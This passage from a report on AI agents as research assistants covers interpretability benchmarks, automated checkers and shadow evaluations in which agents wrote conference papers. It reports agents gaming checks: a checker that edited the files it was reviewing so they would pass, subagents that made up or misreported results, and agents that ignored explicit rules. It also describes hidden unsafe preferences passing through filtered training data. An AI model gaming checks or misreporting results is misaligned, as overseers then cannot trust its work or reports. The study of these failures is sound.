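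The score is useful for choosing the best of several runs, but it measures only the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe them wrongly. The swap may also fail for heads that do the same job in different layers, because a head's weights are adapted to the vectors that reach its own layer. The human groups score only 0.02 for colored objects, and either the groups or the score could be at fault. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept.

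### Circuits with known answers

Testers can also avoid doubtful labels by building networks whose mechanisms they already know. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, did this with 84 small transformers. Each began as a short program, which a compiler turned into network weights. Further training then made the weights look more like those of an ordinary network while preserving each component's function.

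One of the programs outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input *x a x*, it outputs 1, 0.5 and 0.67. An MLP in the first layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The team labeled all 163 components by tracing them back to the programs. Each label has a short description and one of five tags, such as "indicator" for the MLP and "aggregator" for the head. The team left out two IOI circuits because agents might remember the answer.

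Khan and colleagues ran their agent, HyVE, with four models. HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it, usually by disabling the component or patching its output. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another. It sees the list of tags only at the end, so the list can't steer its hypotheses.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
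|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores make the agents look better than they are. An agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%, because that is the right tag for 72 of the 163 components. The descriptions are harder to guess. A partly correct one earns 0.5, so an average of 0.59 means even the best model made many mistakes about how the components work. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better at saying what the whole circuit computes. But HyVE also receives five examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and for a simple program these may be enough to guess the task without understanding any component.

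GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, including their own. To limit favoritism, Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades. Two people also graded 68 of the component descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Their chance-corrected agreement with the models was 0.76, compared with 0.83 between the two people.

The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. Most failures came later, when a model planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or ran out of attempts before resolving the question. No model was best at everything. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but about half of its code failed to run.

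Agents may find it harder to come up with hypotheses outside this benchmark. Its circuits have about two components on average, each carrying out one step of a short program. Nothing in the benchmark resembles modular addition, where the researchers had to think of looking for waves before their tests could help.

Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a circuit from Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers and was not purpose-built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Claude also accounted for components that turned out to be redundant. This test is closer to real use, but the circuit comes from a 2025 paper, so memorization may have helped the models somewhat.

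### Checking an explanation by running the code

Agents can also check explanations that people or other agents have written. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to check research on mechanisms. It reads the report, the plan, the code and the data, and reruns the experiments. It then fills in a yes-or-no checklist on whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings carry over to new models or inputs.

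MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code with Scribe, a tool from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Scribe lets an agent run code in small steps in a Jupyter notebook and automatically saves the code and its output. A person can follow what the agent tried, including the errors, instead of relying on its final report.

Bai and colleagues tested the checker on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by pursuing open-ended questions, such as which components handle sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. Three team members filled in the same checklists by hand, one person per project.

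More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The standard was strict, since an item had to pass in all three runs of the checker, but some of the failures were serious. In a replication of the indirect object identification (IOI) work, the agent reported that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis, but its proposed circuit had achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, disabling the proposed circuit did less damage than disabling random components.

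The checker agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. Two versions that couldn't run code agreed with them only about 45% of the time on average, mostly because they marked too many projects as failing. One could read the code and the other only the report, so reading the code without running it didn't solve the problem.

The experts found 87 problems, and the checker caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed. For example, in a project where the experts noticed nothing wrong, an agent had calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The checker used the whole dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66. The experts later rated the checker's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the extra problems were real. But they had also designed the checker, and nobody independent reviewed the 51 extra problems.

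In these disagreements, sometimes the expert was wrong and sometimes the checker was. An expert criticized one agent for switching to a larger version of GPT-2 without justification, but the code showed that it switched only after the first model failed to load. In another project, a report gave a neuron a support value of +0.13 for its role in multilingual tasks. An expert noticed that the number came from the translation task alone, which the checker had missed.

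Other disagreements came from the checklist. The checker marked code as redundant when an agent had copied the same block for several inputs, while the experts accepted it. The checker also sometimes accepted that a finding generalized if the early layers of a new model played a roughly similar role, but the experts wanted evidence about the particular mechanism. Rerunning the experiment doesn't settle this disagreement, because someone has to decide how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same.

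The experts spent 2.2 hours on each project on average, and the checker usually took less than an hour. But in early runs the checker sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check to make them pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

### Systems that claim new mechanisms

An agent given a finished circuit can only describe it. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that also chooses what to look for. A person provides a research objective and success criteria, and can step in at any stage. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 then propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise.

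People also gave the system many resources in advance. It can search a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields. It has code for 32 analysis methods, with notes on when each one works and what to do when it fails. These notes contain much of the practical judgment that a new researcher would otherwise have to learn.

Wang and colleagues report four discoveries, and the one closest to the circuits discussed so far concerns belief. A model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. The model must then say either where James thinks the final is or where it really is. Mechanist looked for attention heads that matter for each answer in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, and disabled them.

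| Heads disabled | Correct about what James thinks | Correct about the facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Disabling random heads instead had little effect, and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. Mechanist found a similar split in OLMo, another family of open models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separate heads for their own beliefs and for other people's.

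The experiment shows that these heads matter for these prompts, but it is much weaker evidence that they represent beliefs. Both questions repeat words from the sentence about James ("is held in"), so an induction head would copy Los Angeles. The layer 4 head might therefore be helping the model copy, and the other three might be suppressing the copying. The timing also fits this explanation, since the model could already report James's belief well by training step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, which is within the window where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

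If the layer 4 head only copied Los Angeles, as in the simplest version of this alternative, removing it should have improved the model's answers to the factual question, but it didn't. Comparisons with random heads can't distinguish the two accounts. Measuring the head's induction score would help, as would testing the model on prompts that repeat a phrase without mentioning anyone's beliefs.

Mechanist then amplified the belief heads while the models answered. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 8.8 points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 points in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Telling the models in the prompt which kind of answer to give helped less. But the largest gain came in the smallest model, where Mechanist could not isolate the heads cleanly, so the improvement is not strong evidence for the theory of belief heads, even if it is useful.

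Another discovery builds on the owl experiment by Evans's team, in which a model picked up a preference from lists of numbers. Mechanist trained a teacher model to give dangerous advice about laboratory work, had it answer safety questions, and kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe. A student model trained on those answers then chose unsafe options on 48.6% of questions with pictures, compared with 18.3% for a student trained by an ordinary teacher. In a similar test, an image model that preferred bananas passed on this preference through pictures of other fruit.

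It is unclear which model was the teacher in the laboratory result. The main account names Qwen3.5-9B, but the appendix names an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This matters because the preference for owls passed on most strongly between models with the same base. If the teacher was the older model, the student may have learned from slightly bad advice that GPT-4o missed, which would be less surprising. A checker with access to the training code could look for this kind of mismatch.

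AI models did most of the verification. One of Mechanist's own agents checked whether each result could be traced to a real experiment and whether it held up with other methods, datasets or models. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the work. Three human experts graded Mechanist's attempts to test the claims of 16 published papers, but they did not grade the four discoveries. They scored these attempts between 83% and 92% on the use of data, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code without the added resources.

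That comparison suggests that the library of methods helped. In one experiment, Claude Code replaced the required method with a more familiar one, while Mechanist used the correct method. But the systems already had the claim to test, so the reproductions provide little evidence about whether Mechanist can judge a new claim. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the criteria, partly to safeguard the reliability of the findings.

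### Prediction and insight

An explanation can predict a system's behavior without helping anyone understand it. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure prediction and understanding separately in *EurekaBench*. They worked with scientists to set 26 problems that researchers have only partly solved. Three concern language models, and the others come from neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics and chemistry. Each problem starts from a puzzling observation and gives the agent a simulator, a dataset or a model to experiment with.

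The agent submits a written explanation, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments. The benchmark scores predictive accuracy by running the program on unseen data. For insight, it has 306 yes-or-no questions about what the explanation can account for. In a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for example, one question is whether the explanation accounts for why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the answers and can run further experiments to see whether an insight follows from the explanation. They also check that the explanation doesn't violate basic assumptions of the field.

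| Researcher | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
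| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |

The best agents nearly match the scientists at prediction but fall well short on insight. The comparison favors the scientists in several ways, however. The human entry is the current state of published research on each problem, and Geng and colleagues drew some of the insight questions from that same research. The other questions came from open problems in those studies and from the experts' suggestions, which helps explain why the scientists didn't score 100%. An agent would get no credit for an important finding that the questions didn't cover. The agents also had one GPU and four hours per problem, while the scientists had no such limit.

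The grading favors the agents, because an explanation earns credit if a judge can derive an insight from it, even if the agent never noticed the insight. When the judges could credit only what the agents had stated and tested themselves, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Scientists who reviewed some of the submissions also thought the automatic grades were sometimes too high. A fusion expert rated Fable 5.1's work on a reactor problem above the other submissions, but compared it to that of a master's student.

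So the exact gap between people and agents doesn't mean much. Comparisons among the agents are more informative, because they all faced the same questions, limits and judges. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on prediction but 13 points apart on insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the agent with better predictions had the lower insight score about 40% of the time. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor proxy for insight, whatever the correct human score is.

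Some of the difference between the two leading agents may come from how they handle missing information. One task asked for the mechanism behind a worm's navigation, using a simulator of its nervous system that didn't specify which cells produced the relevant signals. Fable 5.1 chose the cells itself and built an explanation on that choice. GPT-6 Astra reported that it had not established any mechanism and listed what it would need to know. Admitting this earns few insight points, but it also means making fewer claims that could break a basic assumption, and GPT-6 Astra broke the fewest basic assumptions.

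The agents might have been able to find more insights but not known which ones to look for. Geng and colleagues tested this with Fable 5.1 on two problems. Telling it that a good explanation should open up new research raised the insight part of its combined score by 10.0 points on one problem and 7.9 on the other. Giving it the insight questions, which researchers facing a new phenomenon don't have, raised it by 32.5 and 15.8 points. Two problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the size of the change suggests that a large part of the difficulty is working out what an explanation should explain.

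There is little evidence on how well agents explain mechanisms in neural networks. Agents scored relatively low on both prediction and insight in computer science, but that category contains only three problems, all on language models.

The scientists who read the logs found that agents often adjusted settings until a model fitted the data and then presented the fit as a mechanism. They also saw agents reject explanations that the evidence contradicted, so the agents could reason from experiments when they ran the right ones. On the reactor problem, Fable 5.1 suspected that one of its results came from a simulator setting rather than the physics, but it did not test this by changing the setting.

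## Deciding when a question has been answered

In every research project, someone eventually has to decide whether to publish, keep going or give up. Stopping too early leaves the claim without support, while stopping too late uses up compute that another question needed. A score helps with this decision on tasks that have one, but for an open-ended question the researcher has to judge what the results so far have established.

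### What the decision involves

Researchers often have to interpret a null result, meaning an experiment that found no effect. Either there is no effect or the experiment was too small to detect it. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Suppose the final loss of a network varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.02, and a new recipe lowers the average loss by δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about n runs of each recipe, where

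$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Reliably detecting an improvement of 0.02 takes 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes 63. With only three runs of each, the chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02 is about 23%. A script would report "not significant" for a null result from either three or 16 runs of each recipe, but the two results should affect a researcher's beliefs differently. A researcher who thought the recipe had a 50% chance of giving this improvement should still think it has a 45% chance after the null result from three runs, but only a 17% chance after the one from 16.

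More runs don't help if the experiment couldn't have shown the effect. Researchers check for this with a positive control, running the same test on a case where they know the effect exists.

Whether to abandon an approach depends on the power of the tests it failed, the time left and the alternatives. Authors also have to decide which criticisms are fatal. They can answer some with a sentence and others with an extra experiment, but a few require starting again. The main claim also has to match what the experiments tested, which is why Olsson's team hedged its claim about induction heads in large models.

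### The shadow evaluations

In shadow evaluations published in August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents make these decisions. They used two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and whose findings the agents couldn't look up or remember. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

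One question was about personas, the stable patterns of behavior that language models show. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful, for example, changes its parameters, and the change can be treated as a direction in parameter space. The agent had to find out whether such directions can describe and control a model's persona, and to test whether they affect some behavior that it hadn't directly trained.

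The other question was about TabPFN and similar networks, which read a set of labeled examples from a table and label new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop without warning when the new rows come from a different distribution, such as patients at a different hospital. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm couldn't use the correct labels for the new rows, and it had to use something specific to this kind of network.

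The Opus 4.8 agents ran inside OpenClaw, a framework that works with models from different companies. Besides the six days and $3,000 of model credits, each had GPU time, its own virtual machine, and access to the web and three outside AI reviewing tools. Each could also start subagents, including one that saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it as a conference referee would. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early, so in the main runs the team blocked agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

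People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to understand.

### The personas run

The personas agent planned to evaluate three methods during about 42 hours of exploration. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

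The agent had hoped to show that a trait trained into a model also changes behavior that the training didn't target. It found no such transfer in an early test, so it dropped this claim and used its compute on the negative result, which it replicated on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.

These repetitions added less evidence than they seemed to. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, noted that the agent trained its models on small sets of text that it wrote itself or had the models generate. He thought this was largely why the models never showed harmful behavior such as emergent misalignment, which is difficult to produce even on purpose. Without a positive control, running the same weak test on a larger model can't show whether traits transfer.

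The agent's own reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10. The agent then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. One compared its method with activation steering, which changes a network's internal signals while it runs, using the same training budget for both. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent conceded in the final version that changing the parameters works no better than steering.

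When the agent reported that it was done, its reviewer still rated the paper below a weak accept. The agent used the extra 24 hours to try one more method, in a nine-hour test on three GPUs. The method failed, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

The agent ran new experiments in response to criticism and gave up a claim that the evidence contradicted. But the choices Africa objected to most were still in the final paper. He thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). It mainly measured each trait by counting words from an associated list, which is potentially circular because the training text was full of such words. In a progress report, Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

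### The detector run

The agent working on TabPFN considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind requested could exist, and committed to this conclusion 40 hours earlier than it had planned. Its drafts went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its reviewer returned a "Weak Reject" every time. The agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats.

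The paper concluded that no alarm can detect a shift in which the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed. This follows from the setup, because without labels there is nothing different to detect. The paper also concluded that signals from inside the network are no better than methods that use only its outputs. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this general claim "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

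In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so a narrower claim would probably have been correct, though much less interesting. The agent also proposed a detector that uses only the network's outputs. On artificial shifts, the detector beat two published methods with a score of 0.76, where guessing would score 0.5, but it scored only 0.60 on real shifts. Nguyen thought it largely repeated earlier work.

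### Grades and failure modes

Both reviewers rejected the papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. After reading the logs, the team identified five recurring failures:

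- Poor judgment about what counts as publishable research. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and drew conclusions before the evidence justified them.
- Uncreative responses to problems. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But when those hypotheses failed, the agents didn't redesign the experiments or reframe the question.
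- Ineffective backtracking. The agents reran experiments and added checks, but never abandoned a whole approach and started over. They could have given the problem to a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, but rarely did.
- Poor awareness of resources. The runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.
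- Instruction drift. Over time the agents stopped following explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

These categories involve some interpretation. The team's members disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The task may also have encouraged the negative results, because the agents had to hand in a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, while a human researcher could have dropped the project.

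### What the agents did well

The agents did the engineering without help, except with the OpenClaw bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented GPUs that kept crashing and collected outside reviews by email. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely problems had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but neither agent did. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers.

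Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting results to support a better story. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. When a replication briefly seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Some collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

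The personas agent produced one finding that Africa thought was significant. It fine-tuned a model on the style of a misaligned model's answers, without the harmful content, and the model picked up the style without behaving badly in other ways, which people who know about emergent misalignment might not have expected. But the weak training data that Africa criticized could also explain this result, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with better data.

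### The gap between reviewing and doing

The agents' own reviewers had raised many of the objections that the human experts later made.

| Human expert's objection | AI reviewer's version |
|---|---|
| The personality traits look hand-picked | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Counting words from a list may be a circular measure | A fixed word list can't separate verbosity from topic |
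| A few failed signals don't show that none can work | A null result on six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage |
| The agent rebuilt a rival method whose code was public | Beating a rebuilt version is weaker evidence than beating the released code |

The AI reviewers raised the serious objections but listed them alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Human experts also make long lists, but they can say which items matter. Nguyen asked for tests on more real datasets but said these would not change his score. The paper lacked an original contribution, and more testing would not have supplied one.

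The agents were also bad at choosing between reviewers. The most lenient of the three outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other two were much more critical, but both agents cited the favorable verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, published in May 2026, had already concluded that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

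Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it. Developers could train agents against a reliable AI reviewer, much as they train them on scored tasks. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts both times. The AI reviewers also mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Researchers could test the reviewers by mixing the agents' papers with strong human papers on the same questions and seeing whether the reviewers can tell them apart.

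Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers agree more about a paper's strengths and weaknesses than about whether it is good enough. Two models reviewed the five papers that Fujimura's agent had written on questions it chose itself. Both rated correctness highest and gave low marks for novelty, generality and clarity. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon judged all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder gave a clear yes in only 3 of its 10 reviews. An agent that stops when its reviewer approves the paper would stop at different times depending on the reviewer.

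AI judges may also reward caution. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) says that nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on the platform alphaXiv between August and November 2026. Two AI judges compared 202 of these papers with recent human ones without knowing which were which. They gave the agents' papers 9.32 out of 10 for how well the evidence supported the claims and the human papers 7.23, but rated the agents' papers slightly lower for novelty, at 7.05 against 7.45. An agent can raise its score for supported claims by claiming less, which is how the TabPFN agent handled criticism. The human reviewers in the shadow evaluations gave Kirgis's agents credit for admitting limitations but still rejected the papers.

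The political scientist Gary King and his colleague Steven Worthington are more optimistic about AI reviewers. They compared human and AI reviews of journal submissions and found the AI reviews better on nearly every measure. Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that their paper doesn't support its main claim, and Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly critical when he gave it the paper. Even if King and Worthington are right, a better review is useful to an agent only if the agent can tell which parts should make it change its approach.

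### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Only five runs addressed the two questions, including two pilots without extended reasoning. The pilot papers were too poor to send to the reviewers, so more reasoning did help.

The graders knew an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves, and are coauthors of the evaluation, so they were neither blind nor independent. Africa's side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper" shows that he was comparing the two. But his formal objections, such as the circular measure, would apply whatever approach he preferred. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and acknowledges that these doubts could have affected its choices.

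The agents might have done better with a different scaffold, meaning the software and instructions around the model. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* news report, an outside expert argues that tighter constraints would have prevented some of the failures. OpenClaw's bug also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent 5 times, and they lost some context each time. This could have contributed to the instruction drift, although Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it changed the results.

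To check, they reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever this agent stopped early, a loop had another model review the paper and prompted the agent to continue. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, before the agent began to scale up its best candidate. It produced another underpowered negative paper with no novel contribution. It did write down its hypotheses in advance and, unlike the Opus agent in most of its experiments, tested them on a real dataset with a distribution shift.

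The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 alone caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds in general because it covered only one of the two questions and reused nearly all of the original instructions. Kirgis and colleagues also spent less time refining the Codex setup. They had earlier asked Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold based on the pilot logs, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems.

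### Results with newer models

Kirgis and colleagues don't appear to have published results from their planned follow-ups as of early December 2026. Fable 5, one of the models they want to test, is harder to test because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, so the team has been trying to get fuller access.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a summary of work by the research organization Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. A measurable goal wasn't enough when the agents had to come up with something new.

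In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 papers in the computational and physical sciences. The original papers' authors proposed the directions and set the conditions for success. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 submissions, and none met all the requirements. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyzes the same submissions and reports that only 21 passed the research integrity check. The check covers, for example, whether the reported numbers come from recorded outputs and whether the code matches the described method. One failed item fails the whole check, and an AI did the grading. Still, the low pass rate suggests that the honest reporting in the shadow evaluations may not be typical.

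*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) distinguishes between doing parts of a physics investigation well and completing all of it. Opus 5 had the highest score of the models tested on the individual requirements, 6.29 out of 10, but completed the whole investigation in only 32.7% of attempts, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The problem of deciding which criticisms matter may persist too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November 2026. In an exercise with biologists, Anthropic found the model highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but poorly calibrated about how novel an idea was and which technical details were important. The exercise was in biology rather than deep learning, but the assessment closely matches what Africa and Nguyen found with an older model.

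### Peer review as a test

Developers can also submit an automated researcher's papers to a conference. The reviewers don't know who wrote them and have no competing answer to defend, which avoids two of the biggest problems with shadow evaluations. Besides the workshop paper from The AI Scientist, the system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers.

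However, acceptance depends heavily on chance. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. If each committee accepts 25% of papers and half of its choices differ from the other's, 12.5% of papers are accepted only by the first committee and 12.5% only by the second, so they disagree on 25% of papers.

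A developer can also submit many papers, because generating them takes little effort. If a mediocre paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, ten such papers have a 94% chance of producing at least one acceptance. The developer could then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Reviewers may spend only a few hours on a paper outside their specialty, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to check every line. Africa and Nguyen had spent months on their questions, so they were more likely to notice a circular measure or a method that repeated earlier work.

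Shadow evaluations are slow because they depend on that expertise. Each one needs authors willing to share an unpublished question and spend days on a review, which is why Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers. Conferences can handle many more, but their verdicts are weak evidence about an automated researcher unless the developer reports everything it submitted and how it chose those papers. People chose The AI Scientist's three workshop submissions, for example, so its one success doesn't show how often the system's unfiltered papers would have passed.

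## Dividing the work between people and agents

Shadow evaluations and conference submissions test agents that do a whole project alone, but most researchers give agents part of a project and do the rest themselves. AI companies have divided work this way on the largest scale, and most of the evidence about how well it works comes from their own reports.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning that Claude carries out the work and people supervise (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A share like this can also rise because agents take on extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

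OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome, so the figure probably covers few open-ended tasks.

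OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August 2026, though high-level planning was still a minimal share. Planning takes few words, so its small share alone doesn't show that agents play no part in it. But OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

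OpenAI reports that by August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic reports that agents its employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. None of these numbers measures scientific progress, because an agent can spend many hours on a bad idea.

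Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, and that the share of sessions spent on setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Human code review has become the bottleneck at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its hiring managers now look for autonomy and judgment more than specific technical expertise, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%. If researchers learn judgment by doing routine work first, hiring a smaller share of juniors may leave the company short of people with judgment.

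The best outside estimate comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to training data, unreleased results and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and most of that to AI assisting people rather than working on its own.

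METR cautions that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also notes that Anthropic could censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual.

Even so, 1.9 is far below what employees report. In informal Slack polls, some put their own speedup at up to 12 times. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, summarized by gentic.news, the median estimate was about four times the output. These figures measure something different from the 1.9, since a person can work much faster while the project waits for compute or a colleague's review. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated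 answers to such surveys.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that rely less on opinion. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that pays for things like compute instead of salaries. It should rise if agents are replacing researchers. But outsiders can't calculate it without the companies' help, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

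### Will judgment stay with people?

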